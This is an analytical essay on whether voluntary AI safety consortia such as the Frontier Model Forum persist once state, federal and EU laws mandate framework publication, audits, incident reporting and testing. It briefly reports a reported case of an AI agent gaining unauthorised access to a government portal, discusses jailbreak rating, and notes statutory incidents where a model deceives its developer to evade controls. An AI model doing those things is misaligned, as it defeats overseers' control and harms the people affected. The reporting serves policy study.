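# Whether voluntary AI safety consortia survive when regulation takes over their functions

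## What do AI's voluntary safety bodies do, and what would count as decline?

A voluntary AI safety consortium is a body that competing AI developers join by choice to do safety work together. The members might agree on good practice, build shared tests, or warn one another about attacks. Governments have begun to make parts of this work compulsory. A mandate is a legal duty on firms to do something that a voluntary body already did or encouraged. Nobody yet knows whether the consortia will carry on, close or turn into something else once mandates cover much of what they do. That question is hard to ask properly without first settling what these bodies do and what would count as decline.

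### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum fits the description most closely. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 as a body for the safety of "frontier" models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the text of the joint announcement, lists three tasks for the first year: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership was the same in June 2026, when Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director since October 2023, named the six firms in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

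The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such bodies may lobby, and many exist mainly to do so. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, the Forum does not lobby, although it does send comments to government agencies that request them. Each voting member appoints one director. The six directors named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) all work for member firms, and three have "policy" in their job titles. The founders had also promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance lists only the executive director and the board of member representatives. So the companies whose conduct the Forum is meant to improve also control it, and they could shrink or close it without anyone else's approval.

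The Forum's members also pay for it. In its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum took in $2.0 million in membership dues and spent $1.03 million, about a fifth of it on lawyers, according to its tax return, which is reproduced on the website Siviq. The separate AI Safety Fund gives research grants with money from the four founding firms and philanthropists. It has made two rounds of grants, the first giving $4 million to 12 recipients and the second a little over $5.2 million to 11.

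Few companies are eligible to join the Frontier Model Forum. An applicant must have a frontier model, defined as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires an applicant to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and show that it supports outside evaluation. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

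### Four kinds of work

Voluntary safety bodies in AI and older industries do four kinds of work, though a given body may do only one or two.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's publicly visible work is writing practices and standards. Much of it concerns frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it looks for, the threshold at which it will look more closely, and the safeguards it will then add. Each of the six members has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses the difficulty of setting thresholds for that risk. The Forum's newer *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.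 An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Partnership on AI, which includes civil society groups and academics as well as companies, also works on shared practices.

The second kind of work is inspecting or advising members, where people from the body look at how a firm operates and tell it what to fix. The nearest example in AI is still only planned. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays the same reporting, adds that the body would set qualifications for independent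 auditors of AI models and labs. Its planners are still arguing about whether it should also test models itself, alongside the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think lacks the resources to test thoroughly. All of this comes from unnamed people at an early stage, and the details could easily change. The Forum asks for evidence when a firm applies to join, but its published criteria don't mention any later inspection.

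The third kind is sharing incident and threat data. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

The fourth is maintaining tests. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, maintains a family of safety benchmarks called AILuminate and has run one of them on 39 models. The Forum has mostly helped pay for tests that others build. One grant from the AI Safety Fund went to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the non-profit SecureBio developed to test whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses.

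The split matters because a single law is unlikely to affect all four lines of work. A duty to publish a safety framework overlaps with the Forum's writing but not its threat sharing, while a duty to report incidents to an agency overlaps more with the threat sharing than with the writing. A body could lose one line of work to the state and do more of another, and a single verdict on the whole body would hide both changes.

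### Between self-regulation and law

Scholars of regulation place industry bodies on a scale by how much the state intervenes. At one end is pure self-regulation, where firms write their own rules and any enforcement is left to them. At the other end is government regulation, where the state writes the rules, inspects firms and punishes violations. Co-regulation covers the wide range between them. For example, the state may set a goal and let the industry write the detailed rules, or it may let an industry body enforce the rules under state supervision.

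A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often with powers that the state grants and supervises. Many SROs are therefore a form of co-regulation, despite the name. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It examines and fines brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and federal law requires most of those that deal with the public to join.

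The Frontier Model Forum sits at the voluntary end and arguably falls short of self-regulation, since it writes advice and its published criteria set no penalty for ignoring it. The planned Standards Authority is harder to place. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, which can fine a firm or bar it from the business because a statute backs its decisions. Without state involvement, the Standards Authority, as reported, would have only the authority its members agreed to give it. Asianet Newsable says the companies had wanted federal oversight from the start, but the partnership stalled after the White House told them to find consensus in the industry first.

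### Four outcomes, and why survival is not enough

Once a mandate arrives, four things can happen to a voluntary body.

- **Persistence.** Members remain free to leave, and the body goes on doing the work it did before, at something like the earlier level.
- **Closure.** The body dissolves or stops operating. An announcement or a final tax return normally marks the date.
- **Conversion.** A law or a regulator gives the body legal powers or an official role. The evidence is a statute, a contract or a formal act of recognition.
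- **Persistence in name only.** The body keeps its members and its website, but it no longer does the work for which they founded it.

The definitions leave some room for judgement. A body might convert for one kind of work and persist for another, so each kind should be judged separately. A body's work can also continue after it closes. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum took over the fund and made the second round of grants itself.

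Survival is the easiest outcome to check and probably the least informative. Dues of $2 million, spread over a handful of companies the size of Google and Microsoft, are too small for anyone to have to defend at budget time, whereas leaving a safety organisation like the Forum makes a bad headline. Members can therefore stay for years after they stop sending their good people to meetings. Survival is also a poor measure when a body is converted, because it may keep its name but stop being voluntary.

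A voluntary body can also close because a regulator does the same work better and for every firm in the industry, in which case the public loses nothing. A consortium's decline therefore does not show whether AI systems have become more or less safe.

### What to measure

Membership, the most obvious measure of decline, is misleading in two ways. First, raw counts are not comparable across bodies. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, announced 305 members less than a year after its launch, while the Forum has six and its entry rules allow few more. Changes within one body over time are more informative. Second, even those changes are hard to interpret at the Forum, because its three-year funding commitment may keep members from leaving. If the commitment runs from the date of joining, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027, so their presence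 before then is weak evidence that they value the Forum.

Budget and staff are better measures of decline, since they show what members will pay for. The Frontier Model Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million for its fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025, with programmes taking 55% of spending in one of those years and 61% in the other. Its tax return also shows $2 million but labels the twelve months to June 2024 as fiscal 2023, so it is unclear whether the two $2 million figures describe the same year or successive ones. Revenue rose in either case. There is less information on staff. The return lists one employee and mentions a first hire beyond the executive director in March 2024, and the later annual report gives no headcount. Nearly all public information about the Forum comes from the Forum itself, and the tax return is valuable partly because filing a false one has legal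 consequences.

Output is easy to count, though a count treats a short explainer and a long technical report as equals. According to the dates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, the Forum released one issue brief or technical report in 2023, seven in 2024, eight in 2025 and seven in the first seven months of 2026. The yearly totals don't show a gap of more than five months, between 4 August 2025 and 27 January 2026, when the Forum published neither. An observer in mid-January might well have concluded that the Forum existed in name only, just before it released seven publications in about six months. Evaluators should probably wait for a full year without output before making that judgement, and longer for a body that publishes rarely.

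For a body that shares data, the proportion of members that contribute is a more useful measure than any of these. All six of the Forum's members are party to its sharing agreement, as Meserole told Congress, but a firm can sign and then send nothing, or send only what it would have published anyway. The annual report does not include the number of members that submitted something useful in a given year, so outsiders have only hints. When the Forum released its jailbreak rating method, for example, it printed endorsements from executives at five of its six members, all except Meta. Meta's absence might reflect a real difference in commitment or a slow press office, and it is impossible to tell which from the endorsements alone.

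The last measure is whether organizations outside the body copy its work. A developer that is not a member might adopt the jailbreak ratings, or a standards agency might borrow the Forum's thresholds. The Forum has invited outside comments on the ratings until 21 December 2026, which will give some early sign of interest. Copying would show that six firms' work had reached the rest of the industry, and it could continue after the Forum closed. But it is slow to appear, and it becomes hard to interpret once a mandate is in force, because a firm may follow the Forum's practice only because the law requires something similar.

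## Which of these functions have become legal duties for AI developers?

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already bind developers, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages between then and January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the requirements that the European, Californian and New York rules share, including transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements overlap less with the work of voluntary bodies than the shared terms suggest, because a company can meet each of them alone, while voluntary bodies exist for work that companies do together.

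### Who has to comply, and what a violation costs

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final form of SB 315, use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to these larger developers. Both statutes concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

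The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more developers. It applies to providers of general-purpose models and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The duties began in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

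The maximum penalties differ widely. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It carries civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets the same two limits, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million in the EU for conduct that would cost it at most $1 million in California.

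### Writing practices down

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover the usual thresholds and safeguards, the developer's use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk.

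The Frontier Model Forum's members already have such frameworks. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers published them voluntarily, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The main change for a Forum member is that breaking its own published rules, which used to risk only embarrassment, now violates state law. The change may be much larger for a developer outside the Forum.

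New York and Illinois follow the same model, according to a comparison of the three statutes in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's duties start on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028, but registration with the state and whistleblower protections begin a year earlier (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

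None of these states requires companies to write a common standard, but California and Illinois require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", alongside national and international standards. The Forum's technical reports are an obvious source for those practices. The duty is weak, since a developer only has to describe its approach, and neither statute names the Forum or any other body. Still, it gives members a new reason to keep funding the Forum's reports.

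Europe has gone further and given one voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a legal role. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. No company has to sign, and Meta declined when the Forum's other five members signed. A provider that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, at least until formal European standards exist. Other providers must show compliance another way, and the Commission may take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Forum reports have no such legal role, so if the Forum wants European regulators to use its work, it has to persuade the people who write the Code or the later standards.

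### Inspection

No American state yet requires AI developers to let outsiders inspect them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an annual independent audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, and large frontier developers will have to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to a company from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

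The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor's report covers any material deviations from the law and the quality of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

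In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework on the required subjects and kept to it. The statute doesn't require the auditor to assess the framework's quality, so a company with undemanding thresholds could pass every year. A voluntary body could still send engineers to visit a member and tell it privately if its safeguards are poor.

Illinois requires the audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those barely exist for frontier AI safety. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set qualifications for auditors, which could fill part of this gap.

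As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who would have gained some protection in lawsuits if they took part. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither version required frontier developers to undergo an audit. In July 2026, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) described Illinois as the first state to require one.

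In Europe, the regulator itself inspects AI providers. The European Commission's AI Office can demand a provider's documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model.

### Reporting incidents

California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. The Illinois duty takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

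California and Illinois define an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would apparently have nothing to report under this definition if nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

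The Forum's sharing agreement, by contrast, mostly covers problems found before they cause harm. Members would want to hear about a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models, for example, but it would rarely meet California's definition. So the mandate and the voluntary scheme collect different information, although both are called incident sharing.

The reports also go to different people. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Illinois has similar rules. Neither state includes rival developers among the recipients. They can expect an annual summary of incidents from Illinois, but it will be anonymised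 and aggregated, and the first is due by 1 January 2029. An incident in early 2027 might take nearly two years to appear, with the useful details removed.

### Testing

EU law imposes the clearest duty to test. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. California law is less direct. A developer's framework must cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, and its transparency reports must summarise the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither law prescribes a particular test or funds the development of one.

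Testing by the US government remains optional. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The executive order President Trump signed shortly before the discussion draft appeared in June set up only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

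### What is only proposed

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They split the draft into separate bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

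The bill's duties rise with a developer's size:

- **Every frontier developer** would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
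- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, would also hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation, which would report on them at least every six months.

The verifier would have a more demanding job than an Illinois auditor. It would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. I doubt anyone can calculate that balance today, but the test does address safety rather than paperwork. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

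Two other provisions would have the government take on more of the Forum's work. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so officials would set practices that companies now set for themselves. Stolen weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

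Anthropic has been privately showing lawmakers a rival draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report of October 2026, describes a bill that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and undergo periodic evaluation by outsiders registered with the Commerce Department. To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

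Australia's plan is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six obligations on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, notify the government quickly of significant incidents, publish safety frameworks and keep their practices up to date. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reported that the government expects to legislate in early 2027 and create a regulator, but had not published a bill or any penalties.

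### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That makes federal duties for AI developers more likely, and probably stricter, but Democrats can't impose them alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump has preferred voluntary pledges. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects a push on frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

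The election has also changed the argument over preemption, which is the power of federal law to override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Lau and colleagues noted on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

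Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt at preemption, attached to a defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast described that effort as stalled in the courts by June 2026. No federal statute had overridden the three state laws by the start of December, and with Democrats taking full control of six more state governments, the number of state laws looks more likely to grow than to shrink.

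A federal law could still override some of the requirements in Illinois's statute before they take effect. But it would probably replace the state audit with a federal one, because audits and disclosure are the parts of the debate on which large developers and safety advocates already agree, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whom Saxena quoted.

### What remains voluntary

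The table shows the legal position in December 2026. Its last column lists the parts of each function that no law requires, whether already in force or due to take effect.

| Function | Compulsory now | Compulsory from a set date | Proposed | Left to voluntary bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing practices and standards | Publish and follow a framework (California); document models and manage systemic risk (EU) | Publish a framework (New York, January 2027; Illinois, January 2028) | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks (FRONTIER Act); published frameworks (Australia) | Agreeing on practices across companies |
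| Inspecting or advising members | Answer the AI Office's demands for documents and access (EU) | Annual compliance audit (Illinois, January 2028) | Audits and licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act); outside evaluation (Anthropic's draft, Australia) | Advice from other developers' staff |
| Sharing incident and threat data | Report incidents to the state (California) or the AI Office (EU) | Report incidents to the state within 72 hours (New York and Illinois, January 2027) | Report a wider range of incidents to the Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act); notify the government (Australia) | Warning other developers; sharing vulnerabilities and near misses |
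| Maintaining tests | Evaluate systemic-risk models (EU); publish summaries of risk assessments (California) | Publish summaries of risk assessments (Illinois, by January 2028) | Compulsory testing (Anthropic's draft); verifiers' own benchmarks (FRONTIER Act) | Building and updating shared tests |

No law or bill in the table requires AI developers to share safety information with each other. The developers' duties are to a government, an auditor or the public.

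The EU comes closest to requiring AI developers to share safety information with each other. Its AI Act requires a model's provider to give technical documentation to companies that build products on the model, so they understand its capabilities and limits. But those companies are the provider's customers, and the duty doesn't extend to warning rivals about an attack.

Publication helps rivals a little, because anyone can read a competitor's framework or redacted audit. But California and Illinois let developers redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Companies have the best legal grounds for redacting accounts of how an attacker got past a safeguard, which other developers would most want to read.

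Congress has considered giving such exchanges legal protection without requiring them. The June draft would have renewed the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), provides liability, privacy and antitrust protection for sharing vulnerabilities and incidents. The antitrust protection matters because the companies are direct competitors. Even with it, a developer that discovers a new attack could withhold it from every other developer without breaking any of these laws.

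## Why might a mandate weaken a voluntary body, and why might it strengthen one?

Members of a voluntary body could lose interest even where the law leaves it useful work to do. Firms join such bodies for several reasons, and a mandate can remove some and add others. Economists call it "crowding out" when voluntary effort falls after the state steps in, and "crowding in" when it rises. Both have plausible mechanisms, but each rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies.

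### When the state provides the same thing

A public good, such as a safety test that any developer may use, benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Everyone would prefer the others to contribute, so voluntary contributions usually fall short of what would be best for the group. Benefiting without contributing is called free riding.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that if a government moves income between contributors to a public good, the total amount of the good doesn't change, because each contributor adjusts their contribution by exactly what they gained or lost. A related result is that if a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same good, they cut their gifts dollar for dollar, so the government adds nothing to the total. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government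 subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, credit this second result to a 1982 paper by Warr.

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) uses a game to show how compulsory contributions can displace voluntary ones. Three players each hold seven tokens and choose how many to put into a common fund. If the other two put in three tokens each, a player earns 61 cents by also putting in three, compared with 60 cents for two and 59 for four. The stable outcome is therefore three tokens each, or nine in all. If the government takes two tokens from each player and puts them in the fund, each player does best by adding one more. The fund still holds nine tokens, but voluntary contributions have fallen from nine to three. The tax version of the game simply raises each player's minimum contribution from zero to two, so the arithmetic also fits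 a mandate that makes every firm do a set amount of work.

The tax reduces voluntary giving by the full amount raised only if everyone who pays it was already giving at least that much. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that larger transfers change who contributes, and so change the total. In Andreoni's game, the total rises to twelve tokens if the compulsory contribution is four. Voluntary giving stops because nobody has any reason to add more, but each player earns 86 cents instead of 61.

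The theory also assumes contributors care only about the total contributed. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that people also give because of social pressure, guilt or the "warm glow" of having given. A government's contribution provides none of these, so people don't treat it as a full substitute for their own, and crowding out is only partial. A company doesn't feel a warm glow, but it may gain something from contributing that it couldn't get from a government's contribution. For example, engineers who help write a method for testing models learn things they wouldn't learn from reading the finished document.

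In Andreoni's experiment with 108 economics students, a two-token tax paid into a shared fund partly crowded out voluntary giving. The theory predicted that taxed and untaxed groups would contribute the same total. Taxed players actually contributed 0.57 tokens more on average, including the tax, so the tax displaced 1.43 tokens of voluntary giving, or 71.5% of its value. In the last round of each four-round game, the figure rose to 84%. The averages may understate the effect, because players who wanted to give less than the tax couldn't.

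Estimates from real charities were much lower. Andreoni cites studies that put crowding out at about 28% and 5% for charitable giving in general and about 13% for public radio. He warns that such studies can't separate people's motives from the features of the institutions they give to.

Warr's proof covers a single public good, and he notes that it doesn't extend directly to several. A consortium may provide several, of which a law may supply only one. The proof also applies only if the law provides the same good as the consortium. If a government taxed AI developers to build a public test set, the developers would have good reason to spend less on a private one. Requiring them to file incident reports that only officials read would not give them the same reason to stop warning one another.

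Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors lack information about one another, a dollar of public money can displace less than a dollar of private giving, exactly a dollar, or more. AI companies disclose little about their safety budgets, so the theory gives no firm estimate of how much voluntary work a mandate would displace.

### Nothing left to forestall

Many industry bodies began because firms feared that a law would come if they didn't act themselves, an expectation known as regulatory threat. *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article by the economist Thomas Lyon in the magazine *Regulation*, describes how firms respond to it. Its main example is the American chemical industry after a release of toxic chemicals at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey by the industry's trade association found that Americans trusted chemical companies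 about as little as tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association created a safety programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate", and one of its main aims was to head off what the industry saw as excessive regulation.

Lyon had earlier set out the argument formally with John Maxwell and Steven Hackett in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want less pollution must pay to organise and lobby before they can influence the law, so they do it only if they expect the gains to exceed the cost. Firms can avoid a stricter law by cleaning up just enough to make lobbying no longer worthwhile. The public can still benefit, because citizens get some of the improvement without paying for a political campaign, and they can still lobby if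 the industry does too little.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, put the decision in the regulator's hands. The regulator chooses how hard to push for a law, and pushing harder raises both the chance that the law passes and the cost of the effort. The regulator keeps pushing until the cost of raising that chance a little further equals the benefit. With *p* as the chance of a law, the condition is:

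**marginal cost of raising *p* = public benefit with the law − public benefit without it**

Voluntary effort raises the last term, which shrinks the right-hand side and lowers *p*. As an invented example, suppose the ideal law is worth 10 to the public, doing nothing is worth 0, and the marginal cost is 20 × *p*. If firms do nothing, then 20*p* = 10 and the chance of a law is 50%. If firms voluntarily provide a benefit of 6, then 20*p* = 4 and the chance falls to 20%.

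Suppose a law would cost a firm 8, a voluntary effort would cost it 2, and the voluntary effort would cut the chance of the law passing from 50% to 20%. If the firm does nothing, its expected cost is 4. If it acts voluntarily, it has a 20% chance of paying 8 and an 80% chance of paying 2, for an expected cost of 3.2, so acting early saves it money on average.

Once a law has passed, a voluntary body can no longer save its members money by preventing it. Fleckinger and Glachant make a similar point about voluntary agreements between firms and regulators. A regulator who legislated first and negotiated afterwards would remove a firm's incentive to sign, because the threat of a law makes the agreement attractive. If a body exists mainly because its members fear regulation, they should start to withdraw soon after the law passes.

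Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of their argument on toxic chemical releases in US states from 1988 to 1992. They used membership of conservation groups to measure regulatory threat, since residents who have already organised can lobby more easily. Firms cut releases more where those groups had more members. This fits the theory, but states with many conservationists may also have greener customers or officials who enforce existing laws more strictly, and either could explain the cuts. More importantly for consortia, the study measured what firms did under the threat of regulation and did not cover what they did after a law passed.

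A firm's voluntary action can encourage a law instead of preventing one. Lyon's second example is DuPont, the leading maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common refrigerants that scientists linked to damage to the ozone layer. DuPont's patents had expired and its profit margins on CFCs were thin, but it was ahead of its rivals in developing alternatives. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Regulators took this as a sign that a phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. DuPont gained the most from the stricter rule because its rivals were less prepared.

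Some AI companies may have similarly mixed motives, since several reportedly wanted federal oversight. A company that wants regulation might use a consortium to show that strict rules are practical. So whether a company joins to forestall regulation or to encourage it, it would lose interest after a mandate, at least if the law settles the matter.

### A weaker signal

A company can also use membership to signal to customers, employees and investors that it takes safety seriously. Fleckinger and Glachant describe a line of earlier research in which firms make voluntary commitments to signal their environmental performance. The signal is useful only if outsiders can't easily judge a firm's conduct themselves and careless firms find it hard to join.

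A mandate can weaken a voluntary body by making membership less informative. California now requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so customers can compare the frameworks themselves and learn less than before from a company's membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

Membership should keep some of its value as a signal if the body requires more than the law does. The Forum, for example, admits only companies whose safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and California has no equivalent rule. Few people consider a trade association's membership criteria when choosing a chatbot, but a bank or hospital that buys AI systems might care more.

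Lyon doubted that signals had much commercial value in environmental policy. He judged that green marketing and lower production costs had only modest effects, and that voluntary clean-up was profitable because it gave firms a chance to influence regulation. If the same is true of AI safety, a consortium would lose less support from a weaker signal than from its members no longer having a motive to forestall regulation.

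### Fines and goodwill

Psychologists and economists have also asked whether a penalty can destroy the motive that made people behave well without one. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. According to the paper's 1998 draft, the researchers only recorded late arrivals for the first four weeks, then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. Six centres charged 10 shekels when a parent was more than ten minutes late, and the other four served as a comparison.

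Lateness increased at the centres with the fine. According to a summary on the Israeli website Zviran, the average was initially eight cases a week per centre and rose to about twice that. The number stayed high after the fine ended in the seventeenth week. Lateness at the comparison centres hardly changed throughout.

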